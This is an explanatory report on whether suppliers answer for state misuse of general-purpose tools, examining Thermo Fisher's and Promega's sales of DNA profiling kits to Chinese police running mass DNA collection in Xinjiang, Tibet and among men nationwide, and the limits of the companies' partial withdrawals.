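# Supplier responsibility when general-purpose scientific tools enable state surveillance

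## Police DNA kits and mass DNA collection in China

Supplier responsibility is the question of what a company owes to people whom its customers harm with its products. A supplier makes a product or runs a service and sells it, directly or through others. The question is easy when the product has no legitimate use, but hard when it is a general-purpose tool, which has many legitimate uses and can also be used for abuse, though nobody built it for that.

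The kits and machines that turn a drop of blood into a DNA profile are general-purpose tools. A DNA profile is a short set of numbers, read from a few dozen places in a person's DNA, that identifies that person. Police use these profiles to solve rapes and murders, clear innocent suspects and identify bodies. According to a 2019 Interpol survey cited in *Submission in response to the Office of the High Commissioner* (Dirks, Bernot and Moreau, 2024), a paper for the UN's human rights office, police used DNA analysis in 89 countries and kept DNA databases in 70. Police in China have also used such kits, some of them bought from American companies, to profile millions of people not suspected of a crime.

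### How a DNA profile is made

Nearly all of the human genome's three billion letters are the same from one person to the next. At certain places, though, a short string of letters, often four, repeats several times in a row, and the number of repeats varies between people. Geneticists call such a place a short tandem repeat (STR) or, more loosely, a marker. Everyone has two copies of each marker, one from each parent, so a person might have 12 repeats on one copy and 15 on the other. In practice, the pairs of numbers for about twenty markers are enough to identify one person in the world, except that identical twins share them.

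Laboratories can compare DNA profiles only if they count repeats at the same places in the genome, called markers. The FBI chose 13 markers for its database, CODIS, and later added seven. Chinese police profiles mostly use the CODIS markers too, according to *Genetic Diversity and Phylogenetic Differentiation of Southwestern Chinese Han* (2017).

Adding a person to a DNA database takes four steps, and the first two are collecting a sample and copying its DNA markers. In the Chinese campaigns, an officer or health worker pricks a finger and presses the blood onto a paper card, which goes into an envelope and takes up almost no room. A laboratory worker then puts a speck of the card into a tube and adds the chemicals from a kit. These include primers, which are short pieces of DNA that attach on either side of each marker, and an enzyme that copies the DNA between them. The tube goes through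 about thirty rounds of heating and cooling, each of which roughly doubles the number of copies, until it holds many millions of copies of the markers and little else.

In the third step, a machine called a genetic analyser uses an electric field to pull the copies through a hair-thin tube. Short pieces travel faster than long ones, and a laser lights up a dye on each piece as it passes. The arrival time gives the piece's length and so the number of repeats. For example, Miao, Sun and colleagues (2022) surveyed 598 men in the city of Dezhou by copying 37 markers with a kit from the Chinese firm AGCU and reading the copies on a 3500xL genetic analyser. Finally, software compares the new list of repeat counts with those already on file. A full match points to the same person, and a partial match may point to a parent, child or sibling.

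The analyser lasts for years, but every test uses up some of the kit, so police have to keep buying kits for as long as they collect DNA. A force that wants to profile a million people has to buy chemicals for a million tests.

News reports, and some human rights reports, call genetic analysers "DNA sequencers". These machines can also read the letters of a short stretch of DNA, but the name invites confusion with whole-genome sequencing, in which much more powerful machines read all three billion letters. A whole genome holds clues to a person's diseases, looks and ancestry, whereas a DNA profile shows who someone is and who their close relatives are, and almost nothing about their health. Moreau (2026) separates the two for this reason in *Statement for the Record for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*. He associates genome data with questions of privacy and economic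 advantage, and police identification data with questions of privacy and human rights. However, the blood card still contains the whole genome, and a laboratory that keeps the card can analyse it later.

### One man's sample and his male relatives

Part of the Chinese collection relies on a different kind of profile, the Y-STR profile, which is read only from the Y chromosome. A father passes this chromosome to his sons almost unchanged, whereas nearly all the others are reshuffled in each generation. Men in the same paternal line have nearly identical Y-STR profiles, so the profile alone can identify the line but not an individual man within it.

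In an invented family, old Mr Chen has two sons, Ming and Bo. Ming has a son, Tao, and a daughter, Mei. Bo has a son, Jun, and Jun has a baby boy. A police officer pricks only Tao's finger. Tao inherited his Y chromosome from old Mr Chen through Ming. Bo, Jun and the baby also inherited it from old Mr Chen, so Tao's one sample covers six males in four generations. It does not cover Mei, who has no Y chromosome, or any sons she may have, who will carry their father's.

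Suppose Jun now leaves blood at a burglary or on a banned poster. The laboratory makes a Y-STR profile from the stain and the database returns Tao's name, so the police know only that the blood came from someone in Tao's paternal line. If they also hold the Chens' family tree, they have a list of six males, one of them a baby, which is short enough to check one by one.

Relatives' profiles can differ slightly because the number of repeats occasionally changes between father and son. In *A Family Classification Method Based on Mainstream Haplotypes*, Zang, Zhao and colleagues compared 269 men from 12 Han Chinese families with 45 unrelated men. Relatives differed at no more than seven markers and unrelated men at eleven or more, which was enough to sort all 269 into the right families. But twelve families is a small sample for a country of China's size, and unrelated men sometimes have the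 same profile, as in Dezhou, where 598 unrelated men had only 593 different profiles. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) treat such matches as a real limit of the method. Their remedy is to sequence the markers, which reveals the letters inside the repeats as well as the number of repeats.

In 2016, Y-chromosome testing led police in Gansu province to arrest a man named Gao for killing eleven women and girls, in a case 28 years old. They had taken his uncle's DNA after arresting the uncle for a minor offence, and it showed that the uncle was related to the killer, according to The Independent's *China's 'Ripper' caught after DNA links man to murder*. A Y-chromosome specialist told Sixth Tone, an online magazine in Shanghai, that this had to be the first official use of such testing in a Chinese criminal case. The technique also helps families of the missing. *Future directions of forensic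 DNA databases* (2014) explains that DNA from an uncle or a distant cousin can help identify a missing man, whereas an ordinary profile from so remote a relative would be of little use.

### Three collection programmes

China's Ministry of Public Security, the national police authority, started an ordinary forensic database in the early 2000s. Human Rights Watch reported in 2017 that the database held 44 million entries by late 2015. Three programmes then took DNA from people unconnected to any investigation.

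Xinjiang, in the north-west, is home to ten million Uyghurs and members of other mostly Muslim minorities. Human Rights Watch (2017), in *China: Minority Region Collects DNA from Millions*, translated guidelines that the government of Aksu, a city in the region, sent to its lower offices that July. The guidelines required officials to collect photographs, fingerprints, iris scans, blood types and DNA from every resident aged 12 to 65, and from "focus personnel", people whom the authorities consider a threat to the regime, and their families at any age. Party officials and police took the photographs and scans on home visits. The blood came from a free annual health check called Physicals for All, and local health authorities had to send the blood cards to the county police for profiling. State media counted 18.8 million participants in the 2017 checks. Press coverage and official documents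 about the checks did not mention DNA. A Uyghur man from Kashgar told Human Rights Watch that staying away would have marked him as disloyal.

Police collected DNA openly in the Tibet Autonomous Region. Dirks (2022) traced the programme back to June 2016 in *Mass DNA Collection in the Tibet Autonomous Region from 2016–2022*, a study for the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab. Officers took finger-prick samples from men, women and children in homes, schools, monasteries, fields and building sites. Dirks estimated that they had collected between 919,282 and 1,206,962 samples by July 2022, equal to between 25 and 33 per cent of the region's population of 3.66 million. Human Rights Watch (2022) found reports of collection drives in 14 localities across all seven of the region's prefecture-level areas. In Nyemo county, near Lhasa, the police went into at least three kindergartens.

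Tibet also has mass health checks, and earlier researchers assumed that police got DNA from them. Neither Dirks nor Human Rights Watch found evidence for this. Dirks also notes that the clinics fill vials from a vein, whereas the police need only a pinprick and a piece of paper.

The largest programme covers the rest of the country and collects DNA only from men and boys. It began in Henan, where police took Y-STR profiles from 5.3 million men between 2014 and 2016, about a tenth of the province's males. Combined with family trees, these profiles covered 98.71 per cent of Henan's men. In November 2017 the Ministry of Public Security held a meeting in the provincial capital and called for the same collection nationwide. *Inside China's DNA dragnet* (Dirks and Leibold 2020), a report for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a Canberra think tank, puts the target at 35 to 70 million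 men and boys. It documents collection in 22 of 31 administrative regions and more than a hundred municipalities by April 2020.

The local routine they describe starts with a meeting where officials sign letters of responsibility. Police officers and village officials then visit families and draw up trees that go back five to eight generations. One county's model chart has spaces for names, mobile numbers and identity card numbers. Officers use the finished trees to pick which men to sample. According to a company that builds DNA databases, they sample one man from a family of five or six and two from a family of up to fifty. The profiles go into a local database, which connects to the provincial and national ones. Most of this happens in villages and small towns, where several generations live close together and can correct each other's memories. Sampling a city full of recent migrants would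 give the police much less for the same effort, since the migrants' paternal lines lead back to the villages.

### How firm the numbers are

No Chinese authority publishes a total for any of the three programmes, so every figure for them is an estimate. The estimate for Tibet is the most careful. Dirks collected 100 public sources, nearly all of them posts by police accounts on the social media platform WeChat, and 44 of these gave numbers. Reports from two counties in the Chamdo area, Lhorong and Dragyab, were complete enough to calculate the share of the population sampled, which was 32.3 per cent in one and 43.9 per cent in the other. For Lhasa, a police report gave one county's sample count and its share of the city's DNA database, which implied that 9.9 per cent of the city's people had been sampled. Dirks applied the Lhasa rate to Nyingtri, because both areas have many Han Chinese residents,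 and applied each of the two Chamdo rates to the remaining 2.48 million people to get the low and high ends of the published range.

The weakest step in the estimate is the extrapolation from two counties to most of a region. Chamdo was the testing ground for the programme, and its police may have been keener than others, a possibility that Dirks raises for Dragyab in particular. The Lhasa figure probably errs in the other direction, because it dates from January 2021 and collection there continued. The one outside check is a 2020 thesis by a police official from another province, which lists 631,460 entries in Tibet's police database by the middle of that year, 134,306 of them new since January. At that pace the database would have reached about 1.17 million entries by mid-2022, which is within the estimated range, near its top. The thesis gives no source for its data, and the database presumably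 includes ordinary criminal cases, so this is only a rough check. Still, an estimate of about a million people looks sound.

The national figure of 35 to 70 million is less certain than the Tibetan figure, and it describes a goal, whereas the Tibetan figure describes samples. Dirks and Leibold drew on the Henan precedent of about 10 per cent, local counts of 8.1 to 26.4 per cent of males, purchase orders for blood cards that implied 7.4 to 26.2 per cent, and the sampling rule for families, which implied at least 5 per cent. Because some areas, including Beijing and Shanghai, seemed to have no collection at all, they discounted the high local values and settled on 5 to 10 per cent of some 700 million males. Human Rights Watch later gave the local range of 8.1 to 26.4 per cent as an estimate for all males in the country. That range is not a sound national estimate, since it would mean up to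 185 million men.

There is no firm estimate of how many people in Xinjiang had their DNA collected. The 18.8 million people who attended health checks are a rough upper bound for that year's blood cards, and the Chinese authorities have denied that the checks included DNA collection. In 2022, Dirks wrote only that the number of samples is probably in the millions. Two years earlier, Dirks and Leibold had counted the region's entire population of 23 million as sampled, which is hard to reconcile with guidelines that exempted most children under 12. They had also counted three million people in Tibet because they assumed that health checks there were used to collect DNA, an assumption that Dirks's later study did not support.

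Those two entries are part of the best-known total. Dirks and Leibold started with an insurance company's figure of 44 million records in 2016, added Xinjiang and Tibet to reach about 70 million, and then added the male programme to reach 105 to 140 million profiles.

Newer estimates are based on little new counting. In September 2022, *China's extensive use of genetic information sounds a warning*, published on ASPI's commentary site The Strategist, reported that more provinces had set up male databases but that the scale had changed little since 2020. In 2024 Dirks and colleagues wrote that the male database might already hold at least 5 per cent of China's males. The most recent estimate, given by Moreau in April 2026, is over 150 million profiles in the national database, against about 20 million in the American one. He calls it reasonable but does not derive it, and he names 100 million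 in 2020 as the last reliable figure, which is the low end of Dirks and Leibold's calculation. The strongest claim the evidence supports is roughly "well over 100 million" profiles.

### Offenders and whole communities

Police notices give many reasons for the collection. A 2019 notice to villagers in Putian, Fujian province, said their blood would help with the census and new identity cards, preserve the genealogical culture of the Chinese people, find lost children and old people, identify disaster victims and solve crimes. Police in Tibet cited crime, terrorism, missing persons and social stability. In Xinjiang the official aims included poverty relief. Texts for a more official readership are blunter. A Hubei edition of the *People's Daily* wrote that the male database would improve the police's ability to "manage and control society", and procurement documents from Gansu obtained by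 the *New York Times* mention managing and controlling people.

The Gansu murders show that some of these reasons have substance, but others fit badly with what the police did. To find abducted children, police need DNA from the parents looking for them, and Dirks observes that elsewhere in China they generally collect DNA for this purpose only from the family. Dirks and colleagues also cite research finding that adding innocent people's profiles to a database did little to reduce crime rates. They found only limited information on whether the male databases help to solve serious cases.

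If the Chinese database holds 150 million profiles, it covers about 11 per cent of the population, similar to the British database, which covered about 10 per cent in 2013, according to *DNA fingerprinting in forensics*. The Chinese programmes differ in whom they include. Databases of offenders and suspects include people because of something they have done or that the police have some ground to suspect, and acquittal can lead to removal. After the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Britain in 2008, for example, the authorities there destroyed 1.76 million profiles of innocent people. The Chinese programmes collect DNA from whole communities, so people are included because they live in a particular county or have a useful place in a family tree, and nothing they do afterwards is a reason for removal.

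Police elsewhere have sometimes tested whole neighbourhoods too. In 2012 Dutch police took samples from 6,600 male volunteers to solve the 1999 rape and murder of a teenage girl. Good practice is to destroy such samples when the investigation ends. Dirks and Leibold found no link to an investigation in any of the hundreds of Chinese collections they examined, and they quote a father who wrote online that an officer had threatened his residency permit unless he gave a sample from his child. Chinese law does not obviously permit these collections. Article 132 of the Criminal Procedure Law lets police take blood only from victims and suspects, and in 2015 the Ministry of Public Security turned down a proposal to collect DNA with identity card registration, citing ethics and privacy.

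The line between the two kinds of database has blurred in other countries as well. American immigration authorities take DNA from people in administrative detention, who need not have been accused of a crime. By December 2025 the FBI held more than 3.34 million such profiles, up from about 23,000 in 2016, and they made up over 17 per cent of the offender index that police search, Biometric Update reported. Even a database limited to convicts can be used to find other people once it contains Y-STR profiles. A man's ordinary profile is enough to identify him if he offends again, so the main use of his Y-STR profile is to find his relatives, as *Considerations on expanding criminal offender DNA databases with Y-STR profiles* (2024) points out.

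### End users, resellers and checks

Arguments about who should have stopped these sales often use terms from trade and export control. The end user is whoever finally holds the product, and the end use is what they do with it. If a county police laboratory buys a kit to profile schoolchildren, the laboratory is the end user and the profiling is the end use. A reseller is a firm that buys a product and sells it on, with or without the supplier's authorisation. When a sale goes through a reseller, the supplier may have only the reseller's name in its records.

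In a know-your-customer (KYC) check, a supplier establishes, before and during a sale, who the buyer is, who owns or controls it and what it wants the product for. The term comes from banking, where the main concern is money laundering. In an end-use check, an inspector visits after delivery to see whether the product is where the buyer said it would be and whether the buyer uses it as declared. An analyser with a serial number is easier to check this way than a kit, which the laboratory uses up.

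## What was sold to Chinese police and when companies withdrew

Most of the evidence on these sales comes from Chinese procurement notices. Police bureaus publish many of their tenders and contracts online, where journalists and researchers have found them. The notices show what goods a bureau planned or agreed to buy, often from a middleman, but rarely how it used them. Nobody has added up all the notices, so there is no reliable total for any supplier.

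Two American companies, Thermo Fisher Scientific and Promega, feature most often. Thermo Fisher, based in Massachusetts, sells almost every kind of laboratory equipment. Its Applied Biosystems brand includes profiling kits and the 3500 series of genetic analysers, one of which the Dezhou researchers used. Promega also makes profiling kits.

### Promega and the Corps police, 2015

In 2015 the police of the Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps announced plans to buy PowerPlex 21, a DNA profiling kit made by Promega. The Corps, also called the Bingtuan, is a state body with over 2.7 million members that runs farms and industries in Xinjiang and can support the army or the police. It has its own administration and courts, and later operated some of the region's internment camps.

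ChinaFile's *American Company Sold DNA Analysis Equipment to Security Officials in Xinjiang* revealed the police's plan to buy PowerPlex 21 from Hangzhou Xinyue Biotechnology, Promega's authorised distributor in the region. The police wanted to profile trace DNA, the tiny amounts people leave on things they touch, well enough to enter the results in a national database. They argued that only PowerPlex 21 could do this and issued a single-source notice, which let them skip open bidding unless someone objected within seven days.

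The notice records a planned purchase, although its headline uses the word "Sold". A sale probably followed, since only an objection could have stopped it, but no contract or sum is on record. The stated purpose was ordinary crime-scene work. A few months earlier, though, the same police force had planned a "DNA Database Data Construction Project" with a forensic centre of the Ministry of Public Security, and Promega's kit would have suited that too. In 2016 the Corps police bought DNA testing equipment from the same distributor, but it is unclear whether any of it was Promega's.

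Police bureaus elsewhere in China were still buying Promega products in 2019. Promega did not substantively answer ChinaFile's questions. After publication, it contacted ChinaFile to correct the original headline, which had called PowerPlex 21 a "DNA sequencer".

### Thermo Fisher in Xinjiang, 2017 to 2019

In May 2017, *Nature* reported on the growing DNA collection in Xinjiang and the equipment police there were buying for it. Also in 2017, Human Rights Watch named Thermo Fisher as the supplier of some of the machines and wrote to the company. According to Wang and Moreau (2024), the company replied that "it is not possible" to monitor the use of all its products and that it expected customers to follow regulations and industry best practice. Wang, then Human Rights Watch's acting China director, and Moreau add that the company did not answer a follow-up letter and took no apparent action.

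Senator Marco Rubio then pushed for a crackdown on the use of American technology in Chinese human rights violations. In February 2019 the *New York Times* published an investigation into the Xinjiang programme. According to Biometric Update's summary, it reported that Thermo Fisher and the Yale geneticist Kenneth Kidd had provided materials that the Chinese authorities needed. Kidd said he had believed his Chinese colleagues were obtaining informed consent.

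Thermo Fisher's decision became public on 20 February 2019, according to *Biotech Giant Thermo Fisher Stops Selling DNA Sequencers in Repressive Chinese Region* (Meyer, 2019). The company attributed it to "fact-specific assessments" without saying which facts. Less than two years earlier it had called monitoring impossible, but it now said it was working with American officials to find out how its technology had been used.

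The company had a large business to protect in China, where it employed nearly 5,000 people and earned a tenth of its 2017 revenue of $20.9 billion. Human identification products accounted for only part of that roughly $2.1 billion.

Later in 2019 the US government put several of Xinjiang's police agencies on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign bodies to which exports need a licence. From then on, both American law and company policy restricted sales to those agencies, but resellers were still supplying Thermo Fisher equipment in the region in 2021.

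### Tibet, 2021 to 2024

No such listing covered the police in Tibet, who went on buying. The Intercept's *Tibetan Police Bought Thermo Fisher DNA Equipment, Chinese Government Documents Show* (2022) describes purchases on three occasions:

- In August 2021, according to documents on a third-party tender site, Tibetan police apparently bought Thermo Fisher equipment. The article gives no sum.
- In October 2021, police in Lhasa spent $173,000 on upgrading a "3500 sequencer". The name and the price both match Thermo Fisher's analyser.
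- In August 2022, Tibetan police agreed to buy more than $160,000 worth of profiling kits and replacement parts, through a Chinese broker.

By then police had been collecting DNA across the region for more than five years. Moreau found the documents for the 2022 deal through the Chinese search engine Baidu. They became public in September 2022, around the same time as the Citizen Lab and Human Rights Watch reports on mass collection in Tibet. Thermo Fisher said it would review the transactions.

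Campaigners started writing to Thermo Fisher in October. Late that year the Congressional-Executive Commission on China, a US government body that monitors human rights there, asked the company's chief executive, Marc Casper, for a "rigorous review" of how police in Tibet were using its products. In January 2023 the company told the lawmakers it was confident that the police were using them as intended, for casework and forensics, according to Fortune's *A US biotech company has halted sales of DNA kits in Tibet*.

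Thermo Fisher says it decided about six months later, in mid-2023, to stop selling the kits in Tibet. It did not announce the decision, which Axios reported in early January 2024 in *Thermo Fisher halts DNA collection kit sales in Tibet*. A spokesperson told Axios that the decision was "based on a number of factors", which the company did not name, and defended the earlier sales as in line with routine forensic work in an area of that size.

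Investors had taken up the campaign in the meantime. The Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility, an American coalition of investors, lists in its database a resolution on Tibet prepared for Thermo Fisher's 2024 shareholder meeting (ICCR, 2026). According to its text, representatives of affected communities had written to the company five times since October 2022, and shareholders had raised the matter at the 2023 annual meeting. The company had replied but refused to meet them. The filers asked the board for an annual human rights impact assessment of the company's sales of human identification products to police, both direct and through third parties. The resolution is marked "Withdrawn for Agreement", which normally means that the filers dropped it after the company offered them something. The entry does not give the terms.

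On 26 December 2023, about a week before the Axios story, Thermo Fisher likely committed to ending its sales in Tibet. The date comes from *ThermoFisher*, a web page by Students for a Free Tibet, one of the groups that campaigned against the sales.

This order of events matters for judging what the pressure achieved. The resolution cites a CNN article of 12 August 2023, so it was finished after the company says it had made its decision. Yet it treats the sales as a current problem. Either its drafters had not been told, or the decision was less settled in mid-2023 than the company later suggested. The only evidence for the earlier decision date is the company's statement. If that date is right, the resolution cannot have caused the decision, but it probably led the company to commit itself to outsiders. The letters from Congress and campaigners came early enough to have influenced the decision.

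The investors had asked for yearly reporting on police sales wherever abuse was likely, but they seem to have settled for less. The publicly known outcome was a halt to sales in one region.

### What each withdrawal covered

| | Xinjiang | Tibet |
|---|---|---|
| Decided | Early 2019 | Mid-2023 |
| Made public | February 2019 | January 2024 |
| Products | Human identification products | Human identification products |
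| Area | Xinjiang | Tibet Autonomous Region |
| Customers | Police bureaus, in the company's later wording; no limit by customer in the first reports | No limit by customer; direct sales and sales to third parties |
| Left out | The company's other products; police in the rest of China | The company's other products; police in the rest of China, including Tibetan areas of neighbouring provinces |

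Some later accounts give other dates. Associated Press' *Detailed findings from AP investigation*, published in September 2025, gives 2021 as the year the company stopped selling in Xinjiang and 2024 as the year it stopped in Tibet. The Xinjiang decision must have come before 2021, because the press reported it in February 2019, and 2024 is the year the Tibet decision became public.

The scope of the Xinjiang withdrawal is less clear. Human Rights Watch's *Thermo Fisher's Necessary, But Insufficient, Step in China*, written that week, describes an end to sales of human identification (HID) technology in the region. The shareholders later quoted narrower wording from the company, which said it ceased "any new sales of HID products to Xinjiang Public Security Bureaus" in March 2019. This wording would allow deliveries under contracts already signed. It also does not make clear whether university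 or hospital laboratories could still buy the products, or whether the Corps police were covered, since the Corps runs its own institutions.

The company's statements on Xinjiang and Tibet also differ on servicing. According to The Intercept, the company said in 2019 that it would neither sell nor service DNA equipment in Xinjiang. Its statement on Tibet mentions only sales. A ban on sales alone has less effect on a police force that already has an analyser.

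The Tibet withdrawal also applies only within the region's administrative border, but samples were collected beyond it. Many Tibetans live in neighbouring provinces such as Qinghai, where one police force posted a photograph of officers watching as boys had their fingers pricked. The company's statement does not rule out sales to that force.

The largest gap in both withdrawals is that they did not cover the rest of China. Xinjiang and the Tibet Autonomous Region together have nearly 30 million people, roughly 2 per cent of the country's population. The male DNA programme took place almost entirely outside these two regions, and Dirks and Leibold's 2020 report identified Thermo Fisher as one of the programme's suppliers.

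In the week of the Xinjiang decision, Human Rights Watch asked the company about sales to police elsewhere in China. Five years later, Wang and Moreau were still waiting for an answer. They wanted the company to stop selling human identification products to any Chinese police, courts or forensic genetics laboratories until it had independent audits of its customers. Mike Gallagher, who chaired the House of Representatives' committee on the Chinese Communist Party, called for an end to sales of DNA collection kits throughout China.

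### Sales in the rest of China in 2026

Thermo Fisher has announced no withdrawal beyond the two regions, and recent evidence suggests its products still reach Chinese police. *Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China's surveillance state brick by brick* (Kang, 2025) reports that the company promoted them to police at conferences and trade shows in 2025.

In November 2025, a seller bidding for a public contract in Hebi, Henan, offered Applied Biosystems supplies for 3500-series analysers, including a gel meant for forensic profiling (*鹤财招标采购-2025-51 投标文件*, 2025).

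The clearest evidence from 2026 comes from Shanghai. In July, the Fengxian district branch of the city's police (上海市公安局奉贤分局, 2026) invited bids for chemicals to test crime-scene evidence in its DNA laboratory. A local reseller, Shanghai Chengming Rongxin Technology, offered many products, including two Thermo Fisher profiling kits. One makes Y-STR profiles, and the other has the catalogue number A35495A, which corresponds to the VeriFiler Plus kit. According to Thermo Fisher Scientific's product page, *VeriFiler™ Plus PCR Amplification Kit*, that kit copies 25 markers, including all those that China's national database requires.

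The reseller's bid includes *关于符合本国产品标准的声明函*, a declaration dated 10 August 2026 that the goods count as Chinese products under a 2025 government purchasing rule. The reseller could list the two American-branded kits because a Thermo Fisher subsidiary makes them in Guangzhou. The bid's table of contents also lists an annual distributor authorisation from Thermo Fisher and a promise of after-sales service, so the reseller was not selling without the maker's knowledge. Five days earlier, the same firm had offered the same two kits to police in the Baoshan district with a similar declaration, 上海诚明融鑫科技有限公司's *关于符合本国产品标准的声明函* (2026).

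These are offers, and the reseller may have lost either contract. But the company had authorised the reseller to sell, and the reseller's bid cites earlier contracts for DNA chemicals with the Fengxian police in 2024 and 2025 and with other Shanghai police units since 2023. Sales to police in the rest of China have almost certainly continued into 2026. Their size is unknown, and the Shanghai tender was for ordinary crime-scene work, so it is not evidence that the kits were used for mass collection.

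Some police forces buy only part of what they need from Thermo Fisher. In *中小企业声明函*, a declaration for a 2026 police tender in Beihai, on China's southern coast, a supplier offered profiling kits from two Chinese makers, and capillaries, gel and buffers from Thermo Fisher's Beijing subsidiary. The supplier listed the subsidiary as a small enterprise with 67 employees.

Much less is documented about other foreign companies. The Associated Press found that the Japanese company Hitachi advertised DNA sequencers to Chinese police in 2021 and that police laboratories bought pipettes from the German company Eppendorf in 2024. Both companies said they respected human rights and declined to describe their business relationships in China. Pipettes are among the most general-purpose scientific tools, since every biology laboratory needs them to measure out liquids.

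### What Thermo Fisher says today

Thermo Fisher Scientific's current policy relies on a Bioethics Committee, which the company describes on its ethics page as a group of senior leaders, including the chief medical and scientific officers and people from the legal and communications departments. If anyone raises an ethical concern about how a customer may be using the company's technology, it goes immediately to this committee, which reports to the chief executive. A board committee that meets at least once a year also receives periodic updates on subjects including DNA analysis for human identification.

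The ethics page describes a procedure but contains little about results. It does not mention any customer the committee has turned down or the test the committee applies. The company supplements its general bioethics policy with position statements on particular issues, but these statements are internal. Outsiders therefore cannot read any rule the company may have on when a police force may not buy profiling kits.

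Thermo Fisher Scientific's *Human Rights and Modern Slavery Transparency Statement 2025* (2026) reports that in 2025 the company began asking distributors and other intermediaries about labour and human rights and requesting compliance certifications. The "vast majority" confirmed that they shared its values, and the rest promised improvements where the company saw a need. The company said it found no material human rights concerns.

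These are the distributors' own answers, and the company does not say how many it asked, in which countries, or whether any question concerned police customers. It gives far more detail about its suppliers, reporting 115 confidential interviews with workers and the closure of 83 per cent of the corrective actions that its audits led to. The law explains part of the difference, because the statement is made under acts that are mostly about forced and child labour. Even so, the company chose to extend its checks to distributors, and a distributor's labour practices have little to do with how a county police laboratory uses a kit.

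The statement does not mention police or human identification products. Neither it nor the ethics page names Xinjiang or Tibet, or any other place or type of customer that the company refuses to supply. Both withdrawals therefore rest on what Thermo Fisher has told journalists, investors and campaigners, and neither page requires the company to announce a reversal.

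## The view that a lawful sale is legitimate and the state answers for misuse

Until it stopped selling in Tibet, Thermo Fisher defended its sales there as ordinary business with the police, and many exporters would defend theirs the same way. On this view, a supplier may sell any product that is legal to sell and has a proper use, and a state that misuses the product is responsible for the misuse.

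### The case from ordinary police work

The fullest statement of this view by anyone involved in the DNA sales is a letter that Thermo Fisher's chief executive sent to four American lawmakers on 24 January 2023. Casper (2023) called DNA identification "an invaluable yet routine forensics tool". His examples were all American: the victims of a collapsed apartment building in Surfside, Florida, the backlog of untested samples from sexual assaults, and the Golden State Killer, whom Californian detectives caught decades after his crimes. A year later, a Thermo Fisher spokesperson told Axios that the technology also helped in "stopping human trafficking and freeing the unjustly accused".

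This argument has force because a supplier cannot make a kit that works only on suspects. A kit copies the same markers whether the blood comes from a murder scene or a kindergarten. The supplier can only sell to a police force or refuse, and refusing also harms people who had no say in what officers did in the villages. If someone rapes a woman in Lhasa and the police laboratory has no kits, it cannot profile the attacker, and a man wrongly arrested for the crime loses the best evidence of his innocence.

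Another question is who should judge which police forces to supply. Police forces worldwide use DNA analysis, and a company that wanted to supply only the blameless ones would have to investigate each of them from abroad. Casper wrote that governments and regulators "can enforce and protect many things we cannot", and that his company obeyed American and other applicable laws. A defender of this view could add that nobody elected a company in Massachusetts to decide which foreign police forces should have forensic tools.

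Casper's own letter undermines the argument that a supplier cannot judge a foreign police force, because in it he vouched for the police in Tibet. The Congressional-Executive Commission on China (2022) had asked whether the company had investigated how those police came to buy its products. Casper replied that it had compared press and NGO reports with its sales data, and he based his confidence in the police on that comparison. He did not mention any enquiry to the police or visit to a laboratory.

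### The Chinese authorities' justification

Chinese officials and state media deny that the police collect DNA for surveillance, but they also defend DNA collection as good police work, and the two defences are hard to reconcile. Liu Pengyu, a spokesman for the embassy in Washington, called the reports of DNA collection for surveillance a "groundless accusation", according to Fortune, and said that the law fully protected the privacy of all citizens. *Experts slam US media outlets after Thermo Fisher stops services in Xizang* (2024), published in the Communist Party newspaper Global Times, credits DNA collection with tracing missing children and fighting human trafficking, both in Tibet (officially "Xizang" in China) and elsewhere. It cites a database for abducted children that the Ministry of Public Security set up in 2009 and that has reunited some families.

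That database is a reasonable use of DNA profiling, and its size shows how few samples its purpose requires. According to Dirks, it held 513,000 samples for the whole of China in 2016. Police in Tibet, which has about a quarter of one per cent of China's population, later took roughly twice as many.

Human Rights Watch found a 2019 report that 3,737 police officers in Chamdo, in eastern Tibet, had gathered data from at least 524,500 residents as part of a drive to build a fingerprint and DNA database of the whole population. The police said the data had produced 1,500 clues and helped them arrest 26 fugitives, about one arrest for every 20,000 people registered. They credited many of the arrests to a campaign against organised crime, which the authorities also used against activists and voluntary associations. Some of the 26 may have been dangerous, but 26 arrests is a very small result from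 registering most of a city's population.

The government's denials are a further problem for this view, which relies on the state to answer for misuse. Dirks describes police in Xinjiang and across China taking millions of samples without independent oversight from courts, the press or civil society. He adds that nothing stops police in Tibet from using a finished database however they like. If the government also denies wrongdoing, in practice nobody answers for misuse.

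### What the August 2022 order could buy

Thermo Fisher's factual defence is easier to test. Its spokesperson said that its sales in Tibet matched "routine forensic investigation in an area of this size". The best-documented sale, an order from August 2022, was worth a little over $160,000. Dividing that sum by the price of a test gives a rough estimate of how many people the police could have profiled with the order.

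The Intercept did not name the kits, so the calculation uses a stand-in. Thermo Fisher Scientific's American catalogue page *GlobalFiler™ PCR Amplification Kit* lists chemicals for 200 tests with one common kit at $5,940, or $29.70 a test. The company's page *GlobalFiler™ Express PCR Amplification Kit* lists another version at $5,210 for 200 tests. Its page *GlobalFiler™ Express PCR Amplification Kit and Prep-n-Go™ Buffer (for buccal swabs)* lists a pack for 1,000 tests, with a liquid for preparing cheek swabs, at $26,740.

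Casper estimated that the order would supply the police for a calendar year and cover about 4,000 samples. The last column of the table compares each result with Dirks's range for Tibet of 919,282 to 1,206,962 samples.

| Basis | Cost per test | Tests for $160,000 | Share of all samples taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalFiler, 200 tests | $29.70 | 5,387 | 0.45 to 0.59% |
| GlobalFiler Express, 200 tests | $26.05 | 6,142 | 0.51 to 0.67% |
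| GlobalFiler Express with buffer, 1,000 tests | $26.74 | 5,983 | 0.50 to 0.65% |
| Casper's estimate | $40, including parts | 4,000 | 0.33 to 0.44% |

Casper's figure is lower than the others because some of the money went to replacement parts. At $29.70 a test, 4,000 tests would cost $118,800, leaving about $41,000 for parts, which is plausible.

On every basis the order covers well under one per cent of all the samples. The catalogue prices are current American ones, and the police in Tibet may have paid less in 2022, but no likely discount changes the result, because a test would have to cost between 13 and 17 cents for $160,000 to cover the whole programme. It is fairer to compare one year's supplies with one year's collection. The police took between 150,000 and 200,000 samples a year over about six years, and the order would cover roughly 3 per cent of a year's samples. Casper was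 right that this order could not have supplied the mass collection.

He then concluded that the police were using the products for casework, but the size of the order does not show this. It limits how many people the police can profile with the kits, but not which people. Dirks cites three reports of collection around Lhasa in 2022, with 2,000 samples from Lhünzhub, 218 from Gyaidar and 1,438 from Churshur. The order could have covered all 3,656 samples from the three drives, with some kits to spare. There is no evidence that the police used it that way, but its size does not rule this out.

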